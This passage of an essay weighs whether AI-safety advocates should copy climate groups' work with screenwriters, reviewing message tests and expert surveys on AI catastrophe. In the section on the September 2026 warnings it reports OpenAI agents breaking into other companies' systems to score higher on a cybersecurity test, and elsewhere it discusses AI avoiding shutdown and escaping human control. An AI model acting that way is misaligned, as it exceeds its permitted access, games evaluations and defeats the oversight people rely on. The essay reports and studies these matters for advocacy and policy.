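Climate groups also had to deal with the wrong kind of story, a problem AI safety groups would recognise. Joyner told Elber, a television writer at the Associated Press, that a big hurdle was writers' tendency to associate climate change with the apocalypse.

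The climate researchers did collect some figures that a study of AI films could imitate. Only 10% of references to extreme weather in the scripts were linked to climate change, and only 12% of references to climate change came up alongside the fossil fuel industry. These figures measure how scripts treat climate change, so they would be useful even if scripts mentioned it often. An AI study could measure how often anyone explains why the machine is dangerous, or how often the company that built it appears.

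### The worry about party politics

Another objection is that comparing AI with climate change could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause. In one online discussion, a commenter feared that right-wing Americans would oppose AI safety as soon as they heard it was "like climate change". Another commenter preferred to compare AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous.

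AI safety groups could lose the agreement between Democrats and Republicans that AI is risky if viewers took a storyline for a Democratic message. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. The parties are further apart on climate change. Giaccardi and colleagues cite a poll in which 94% of Democratic voters and 41% of Republican voters considered it at least a moderately big problem.

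People disagree about how climate change became partisan. Good Energy tells writers that the fossil fuel industry manufactured the division with publicity campaigns. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, which summarises a report by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, puts more of the responsibility on the environmental movement. It argues that climate scientists and environmentalists sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who were still receptive, which gave fossil fuel companies an opening. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* advises other movements to try to stay bipartisan, because partisanship made environmental laws harder to pass.

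*A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* disputes Heninger's account. The reviewer thought the report had critical flaws and would have recommended that an academic conference reject it. If the environmental movement's own choices caused the partisan split, AI safety groups can avoid one by courting both parties. But if industry caused it, AI companies could make AI safety partisan too, however careful those groups are.

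The objection is to comparing AI with climate change in public, but an AI safety group can copy Good Energy's methods without mentioning climate change to viewers.

Avoiding the comparison may not keep AI out of party politics, though. Before the 2024 election, a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would handle AI regulation better than Donald Trump. Democrats and Republicans differed less on this than on any other issue tested, but the gap was still 65 points. In May 2026, the head of The Harris Poll told Axios (2026) that AI firms, with the exception of Anthropic, had "all shifted to the right". A script that makes those firms the villains could look partisan even if nobody in it mentions the climate.

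## The case for stories about present AI harms instead

If a realistic scene can't easily show AI catastrophe, writers could tell stories about the harm AI does now. In such stories, a translator loses her last client to software, a lonely boy confides in a chatbot instead of his parents, a grandmother wires her savings to a caller who has cloned her grandson's voice, or the police use face recognition to find everyone who went to a protest. Writers wouldn't need to forecast anything, and a consultant could back the stories with real cases. On this view, advocates should keep the methods of the climate programme but use them to promote stories about present harms instead of catastrophe.

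Some people who favor stories about present harms think AI catastrophe is far-fetched and that talk of it draws attention away from real victims. Others fear catastrophe but expect anger over lost jobs and harm to children to lead to safety rules sooner than fear of extinction will. The first group would consider a good drama about voice cloning a success in itself, while the second would consider it a success only if it also helped to keep advanced AI under control.

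Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* in the summer of 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The interviewees thought most stories presented AI as either a threat or a cure for everything, and they wanted more about everyday life with it, such as gardening, dating or care for the elderly. Their answers only partly support the case for stories about present harms, because many of the stories they wanted involve no harm, and they counted robots that take people's jobs among the overused ones.

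### A test of 18 short messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for starting with present harms. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, the group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety. The other two work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four fear AI catastrophe too, and say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. That makes them more credible when they conclude that such warnings don't work on most people, although marketing professionals also have an interest in finding that a message needs changing.

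The survey tested which messages would get people to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Fraud and surveillance were not among the themes. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States answered 15 questions each. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is enough for a fairly reliable overall ranking.

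Jobs scored highest. Children also scored very well, and the three messages about them did about equally well, so the wording seems to matter less for that topic. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Respondents picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst more often than as the best, and existential risk scored lowest.

According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in all demographic groups. In the detailed results, it was worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The strongest response to jobs and children came from people aged 65 and over, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality.

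A ranking like this can't show how well any message works. One message has to come last even if they all work, and a person who would sign all 18 petitions could give the same answers as a person who would sign none. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people in focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A drama about a whole office losing its work might help, because it is harder to blame one employee for not retraining when everyone's job is gone.

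The researchers tested short messages, though, not dramas. One of the mental health messages was a sort of story, in which the speaker found AI a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". It did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Yet the same idea could make a good hour of television, which would have time to show why a patient trusted the AI and what happened when she stopped sleeping.

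Longer explanations may also raise more concern about AI catastrophe than a slogan can. In a pilot study that Wilson describes on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence, based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in which a child inherits a huge company and must choose an adult to run it. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. A pilot study is weak evidence, but it suggests that extinction's last place among short messages may not predict how well a longer story about it would work.

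### What people in five countries worry about

Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among the problems people considered important, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 60% were concerned about its effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their children might form a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% worried about their children befriending one.

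The same paper also reports that in various polls, including Seismic's, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. When pollsters ask about each worry separately, loss of control concerns about as many people as jobs do, but it falls behind when people have to choose between them. That ranking matters to a campaigner who has one chance to ask for a signature, but less to a screenwriter, because viewers don't choose a thriller by ranking social problems.

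The survey may be more useful for choosing an audience. The researchers sorted respondents into 20 groups by attitude and singled out two that seemed especially easy to mobilise. "World Guardians" are fairly affluent and socially progressive, sign petitions, worry about climate change and mistrust AI developers. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI eagerly but are twice as likely as the average respondent to think it could soon do almost all of their job. An AI advocacy group could find out which shows either audience watches, as NRDC's staff did for centre-right viewers.

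### Why warnings of extinction may put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological barriers to warnings of AI catastrophe. First, people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, they respond to such reminders by clinging to what they already believe, so a slogan such as "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" may get attention and then make people defensive. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves faster and faster feels unrealistic. Third, people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred this from work in other fields and have no direct experiments on AI.

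Fear of death does not explain the paper's own evidence well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. The paper's most striking data on public interest also involve a death. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, an international meeting on AI safety. They rose in August 2025, along with searches for "AI suicide", when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit that followed. The paper acknowledges that search data are volatile, but these people looked for information on a subject that involved death rather than avoiding it.

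Personal connection explains the pattern better. Most parents can imagine losing a child, and most people have seen pictures of a bombed city. The researchers use this to explain why the nuclear war film *The Day After* succeeded in 1983, when many people still remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen images of Hiroshima. Their explanation accounts for viewers' personal connection to the subject, but not for their willingness to watch a film that reminded them of death. If such reminders reliably drove people away, the film would not have drawn such a huge audience.

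If the main barrier is a lack of personal connection, fiction is better placed than a slogan to overcome it. A viewer who has never encountered a misaligned AI can still spend two hours with an engineer who has, and care what happens to her. Fiction is also better placed to convey exponential growth, because a film like the proposed AI blockbuster can show the whole process in one evening.

### How the Hollywood unions answered the warnings

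In September 2026, AI researchers and company heads gave new warnings that AI could kill everyone. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026) reprints part of an article in which The Verge, a technology news site, asked the entertainment industry for its reaction. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East responded, but Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Lionsgate and other studios that use AI did not. According to The Verge, entertainment unions are urging the public to stay focused on what is already happening.

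The Verge adds that the AI tools used in film production don't seem as dangerous as the systems behind the warnings, but do threaten some people's jobs. SAG-AFTRA has long used the language of catastrophe in this narrower sense. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called AI tools "an existential threat to our livelihood and art" in a statement welcoming Senator Chuck Schumer's work on AI. If a consultant tells actors that AI is an existential threat, they may agree but be thinking of their work rather than human survival.

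Cheng (2026) took a similar line in the Hollywood trade publication TheWrap. *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* argued that the debate over extinction matters less than why nobody has acted. But Cheng proposes overseeing the companies that build AI models, which many people who fear catastrophe also want.

The unions favor measures they know how to win. Crabtree-Ireland called collective bargaining the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) gives this some support, describing union contracts as among the strongest protections American workers have against AI, although nearly 90% of the workforce has no union. SAG-AFTRA members have also signed an open letter supporting the NO FAKES Act, a bill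 against AI deepfakes, according to Fuster's *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (2026).

Unions in the games industry have similar priorities. IWGB Game Workers' *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, a manifesto by unions and works councils from several European countries, focuses on the harm that generative AI is already doing to games and the people who make them. Many of the people an AI safety group would want to advise therefore already have a story about how AI affects their own work.

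### Whether anger about jobs leads to rules about control

People who fear catastrophe have a strong reply, which is that support won through stories about jobs may produce rules that do nothing about loss of control. If a series about an actor whose studio replaces her with a digital copy helped to pass a law against unauthorised copies, performers would be safer, but an AI company could still train a system that it can't control. A tax on AI film characters wouldn't prevent that either.

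The two causes could even conflict. Halting the development of advanced AI might cause a recession, which would give people who joined the campaign in order to save jobs good reason to leave it.

Trippenbach and colleagues answer that some rules address both present harms and catastrophe. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. An inspector with access to an unreleased model could check whether it encourages teenagers to harm themselves, and later whether it tries to avoid being switched off. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a lasting political cause, "the environment".

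They don't claim that this will happen by itself. Campaigns might win only age limits for chatbots or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to inspect AI companies. To avoid this, campaigners would have to present each harm as evidence that the whole industry needs oversight. Screenwriters can help through their choice of culprit. If the boy's chatbot is dangerous because one careless employee ignored a complaint, the obvious remedy is to fire him, but if the company was never required to test the chatbot, viewers may ask why.

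Engagious's dial tests give this answer some support. In the first round, participants backed six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of these specific measures, which suggests that a script should show a particular safeguard instead of a speech about the need for rules.

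But the message that worked best included catastrophe. Engagious recommends beginning with present problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face incident, and then turning to catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it. This is evidence for putting present harms first, but against replacing catastrophe with them. A television series could follow the same order over a season. The early episodes might show an AI company laying off the staff who could have noticed its system's strange behaviour.

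### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics who want no catastrophe stories at all often argue that such stories distract from present harms. An essay in the science magazine Undark suggests that people who build and profit from AI sacrifice far less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm AI already does. A *Nature* editorial, which the 2024 article *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords likewise warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

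Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be consistent across topics. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

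Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. This drop did not appear in the third and largest experiment, where every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, though about equally serious if they happened.

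The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as refuting the distraction claim. It points out that Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result, so any bias probably ran against it. The distraction argument does look wrong as a claim about what the public worries about, at least for people who have just read a few headlines.

The experiments don't settle whether attention to catastrophe takes time and money away from present harms. Survey respondents can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a legislative committee has limited time, which was the House of Lords' concern, and a streaming service that has just bought one AI thriller may turn down the next. Two groups of advocates pitching to the same showrunner could therefore be rivals even if viewers are interested in both subjects.

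The opposite effect matters more to AI safety groups, which need to know whether a story about a lost job or a cloned voice makes viewers more worried about losing control of AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason and make decisions, asked about 16 concerns over AI and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. So people who worry a lot about one AI problem tend to worry about others. But Hoes and Gilardi found that people's views of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct factors. Even a strong link would not show that one worry causes the other, since some people may simply be anxious about technology. A drama about voice cloning could persuade a viewer to set up a family password without making them think more about superintelligence.

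## How far experts agree about climate change and about AI catastrophe

An expert consensus is agreement among nearly all researchers in a field on a stated claim, so comparing expert agreement on climate change and AI depends on the claims chosen. People who argue against copying the climate programme say that climate scientists agree and AI researchers don't, but they usually compare an easy claim about the climate (humans are warming the planet) with a very hard one about AI (it could end humanity).

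### What climate scientists agree about

The well-known 97% figure comes from Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming or climate change from 1991 to 2011. About a third of the abstracts took a position on whether humans were causing the warming, and 97% of those attributed it to humans. Critics point to the two thirds that took no position, but scientists rarely restate what their readers already accept. When the team asked scientists to rate their own full papers, 97% of the papers that took a position again attributed the warming to humans.

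*Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) repeated the exercise with newer work. In a random sample of 3,000 climate papers from 2012 onwards, four expressed doubt that humans are causing climate change.

*Consensus revisited* (Myers and colleagues, 2021) is a fairer comparison with the AI surveys than a count of papers is, because it reports answers from 2,780 Earth scientists. Of these, 91% thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Agreement rose with expertise, reaching 100% among those who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years.

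The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called human influence on global warming "unequivocal" in its sixth assessment. Its best estimate was that people had caused 1.07°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s, essentially all the warming in that period.

Experts agree less on the stronger claims about climate change. The same assessment gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the effects would be very different at the two ends of that range. There is no consensus on whether climate change could cause civilisation to collapse. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) asked whether it could lead to worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and called the subject "dangerously underexplored". Burgess and colleagues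 replied in the same journal that researchers should also avoid overstating catastrophic risks, and that climate research already relied heavily on implausibly high emissions scenarios.

AI catastrophe should therefore be compared with climate collapse, and experts disagree about both. The AI counterpart of "humans are warming the planet" would be a claim about the present, such as "AI systems sometimes do things their makers did not intend." The Hugging Face incident is an example, and a consultant can describe it without forecasting anything.

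Scientists who fear climate collapse and those who doubt it accept the same physics, and disagree mainly about how much warming is coming and how societies would cope with it. AI researchers disagree about the mechanism of catastrophe, including whether a very capable system would have aims of its own. Conitzer argued in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026) that there were still no clear frameworks even for thinking about what would happen if AI systems began designing better AI systems.

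### Why 5% and 3% do not conflict

Two surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. At least half of those who answered the main question on extinction put the chance that AI would cause it, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, at 5% or more. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London surveyed people who had recently written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses and reported that only 3% of researchers worried most about existential risk.

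Both figures can be true of the same people, because Grace asked how likely a disaster was and UCL asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher may put the chance of disaster this century at one in twenty and still answer "misinformation", because she comes across it every day.

The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The researchers read the 3,718 written answers to this question and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. They put 3.4% of answers under existential risk, but had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). If no answer fell into more than one of these three categories, together they cover 8.4% of answers, nearly as many as misinformation, which came third with 8.8%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential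 threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

Combining categories raises the share for rival worries too, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of bad or careless use by people. One respondent worried about what people do with much stupider AI, rather than about a rogue superintelligence "in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". So fear of losing control was a minority answer however one counts, but no worry came close to a majority. The largest single category, malicious use, had only 10.6%.

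Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still fear it. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. In Grace's survey, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The UCL researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely than others to worry about existential risk or alignment, and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

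### Who answered

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends her survey, says that 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers she wrote to took part, against 4% for UCL. The UCL team reports 7.6%, but the two sides are counting different things. UCL invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260 (4.3%). The share who finished is the easiest measure to compare, and it was 14% for Grace and 5.3% for UCL. Grace also paid respondents, while UCL offered them nothing.

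Grace objects that UCL threw out a fifth of its completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only those from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. That rule is normal, but the people it excluded may have differed from the rest. O'Donovan and colleagues also acknowledge that people who choose to answer a survey like theirs are unlikely to be typical.

A low response rate is a problem if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers suggested that this had happened in Grace's survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part because many of them came from what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, did not reply to the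 invitation because she generally ignores strangers who ask her to take on extra work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people who get less email, and pointed out that it left out the conferences on AI ethics.

Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which means few people could have joined in order to sound an alarm, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. She also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

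This is strong evidence that worried people did not inflate the result. But if people who "can't remember thinking about this" give the same figure as everyone else, the figure may reflect general unease as much as expert judgement. Climate change has specialists on the claim in question, and they agree more than scientists in neighbouring fields do. For AI catastrophe, the nearest equivalent is AI safety researchers, many of whom chose the job because they were already worried.

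In a survey from February 2026, the organisers of a private summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, five times the figure in Grace's survey, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One critic complained of an echo chamber, in which organisers invite people who share a set of ideas, give them essays promoting those ideas, and then report what "leaders" believe. An organiser accepted that the invitations favoured a certain outlook, which is natural at a summit on existential risk, but thought the essays had influenced the answers less than the critic supposed.

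People who think the risk is tiny seldom become leaders of groups that try to prevent it. Similarly, Kestin and Soares point to self-selection as one reason why their Harvard audience gave an average estimate of 50.5%, about three times the average among the AI researchers. (The researchers' average was 16.2%, well above their median of 5%, because a minority gave very high numbers.)

### What the numbers mean

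Dietterich also objected that some of Grace's questions told respondents to assume that AI better than humans at every task would eventually exist. This is true of the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, but the questions that produced the headline figure of 5% asked only about "future AI advances". Another critic, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. This is the more serious gap for a screenwriter, because a probability without a mechanism doesn't help with the plot.

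The answers also shift with the wording. Grace's team randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median was 5% when the question was about AI advances in general and 10% when it was about human inability to control AI. The second figure can't logically be higher, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that respondents were giving rough impressions. Grace concedes that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and says people should treat them as rough estimates.

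In an experiment that Grace discusses, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given in the ordinary format. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result, and that someone who really meant 0.0001% would have typed 0 or 1 in her survey, not 5. She is probably right, but her reply doesn't show that people have a stable number in mind before someone asks for it.

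Newspapers reported the result of Grace's survey as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question covered both extinction and severe disempowerment, and Grace says there is some evidence that extinction was only a small part of what respondents feared. The two catastrophes would make different films, because in the second people would survive but permanently lose control of the world.

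The word "catastrophic" can mislead even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 AI experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if things carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five risks still exceeded 10%, including "weapons and cyberattacks" and "inequality and unemployment". But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cost more than that. The study is good evidence that experts expect serious harm from AI soon, but a consultant who quoted it to support a story about extinction would be misusing it.

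### What AI researchers agree about

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a small survey of 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster.) A large majority, 78%, agreed with the modest claim that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to well over 100%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. It is sensible to hold both views, because a risk can deserve researchers' concern even if it is often exaggerated.

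Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a tool that humans can control, and tend to believe that future AI will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn it off. People in the second see AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced systems. Of all respondents, 51% expected these drives and 35% thought we can always just turn off AI that behaves badly. Safety researchers' agreement with the second statement averaged 1.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.9 for academics.

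These disagreements are about what would happen in the story. A writer is likely to ask first why the hero can't just switch the AI off, and the experts in Field's sample gave different answers.

Field thinks part of the disagreement comes from ignorance. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. One of these is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 63% of experts had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with the detailed results. If Field is right, a consultant who explains the arguments could change experts' minds as well as viewers'.

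The correlation doesn't establish that, because people who already find a subject worrying are more likely to read about it. The sample was also small and partly drawn from Field's own contacts. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten answered. Most of the safety researchers who answered, roughly ten people, came from the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What they were asked | Result |
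|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778 authors from leading AI venues | Autumn 2023 | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median 5%, or 10% in one version |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Mid-2024 | What one thing worries you most? | 3.4% of answers named existential risk |
| Field | 111 people in machine learning | Published 2025 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
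| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | How likely is a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or similar within five years? | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Summit survey | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | February 2026 | How likely is extinction or disempowerment by 2100? | Median 25% |

Some advocates nevertheless claim a consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Its evidence includes the 38% of respondents in Grace's survey who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That is a large minority, but the other 62% gave a lower figure. The claim is defensible if it means only that most researchers think the danger deserves attention.

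*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposes a survey of American and Chinese experts on AI risks, but expects that it would currently produce "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". It predicts that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent.

The surveys' dates matter as much as their samples. The two largest surveys ended before August 2024. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. That share may be lower now that the leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

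### The warnings of September 2026

The public alarm began with the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI agents broke into other companies' systems to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, paused some of the company's training and said it might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

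That same month, July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

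On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express the same fear in private.

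The resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Much of the attention came after Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Some people suspected a marketing stunt because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

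Other researchers then gave estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

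Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave no percentage, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If companies build superintelligence without better alignment, Christiano expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

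These numbers can't be averaged. Hubinger's covers ten years, Irving's has no end date, and Williams's applies only if governments do nothing. A researcher who agreed with Williams about the danger of doing nothing could still give Hubinger's figure if she expected governments to act. Even so, estimates from 10% to 70% among people who are all alarmed show far less agreement than climate scientists have about the cause of warming. The people who speak out most are also a biased sample in the same way as the summit was, because an engineer who puts the risk at one in a thousand has little reason to announce it when a colleague resigns.

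The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how the heads of rival AI companies were calling for restraint by mid-September. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the company heads wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. On 28 September, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* a further warning from AI pioneers and executives about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

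The US government was not persuaded. The Treasury replied that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). President Donald Trump made the same argument about China, and on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. His view is not evidence of what experts believe, but a consultant can expect writers and studio executives to have heard it.

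Since the September warnings, no informed person can say that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously. People used to say this, and Grace gives it as a reason for having run her survey. The UCL team had complained, in a passage quoted by Tech Brew (2025), that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drowned out the range of views among researchers. That description doesn't fit the more than a thousand employees who issued a statement, although nobody has worked out what share of the companies' technical staff they represent, and their statement doesn't mention extinction.

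A survey after September could show whether the rest of the field has changed its views. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A search did not find the original survey. A consultant shouldn't put the figure in a guide until someone can check who answered and the exact question. Even then, the figure would show what researchers want done, not how likely they think a catastrophe is, since a researcher might want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks.

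### Does it help to tell people that experts agree?

The lack of expert consensus about AI catastrophe would be a serious handicap for AI safety groups if the public cared a great deal about expert consensus. The best evidence on whether it does comes from *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov and colleagues, 2024), an online experiment with 10,527 people. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others read this and also that 88% of climate scientists agree that it is a crisis. A control group read neither message.

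The first message corrected people's ideas about what scientists think. A before-and-after comparison with the control group showed an effect of 0.47 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who had read the message would have a more accurate idea than a randomly chosen person who had not about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

The message changed people's own views much less. It raised belief in climate change by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, so the figure equivalent to the earlier 63% would be about 53% at most. The effect on worry was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, and the message had no direct effect on support for public action. People learned what scientists thought but mostly kept their own views, which supports the complaint in *Notes from the other existential risk* about repeating the 97%.

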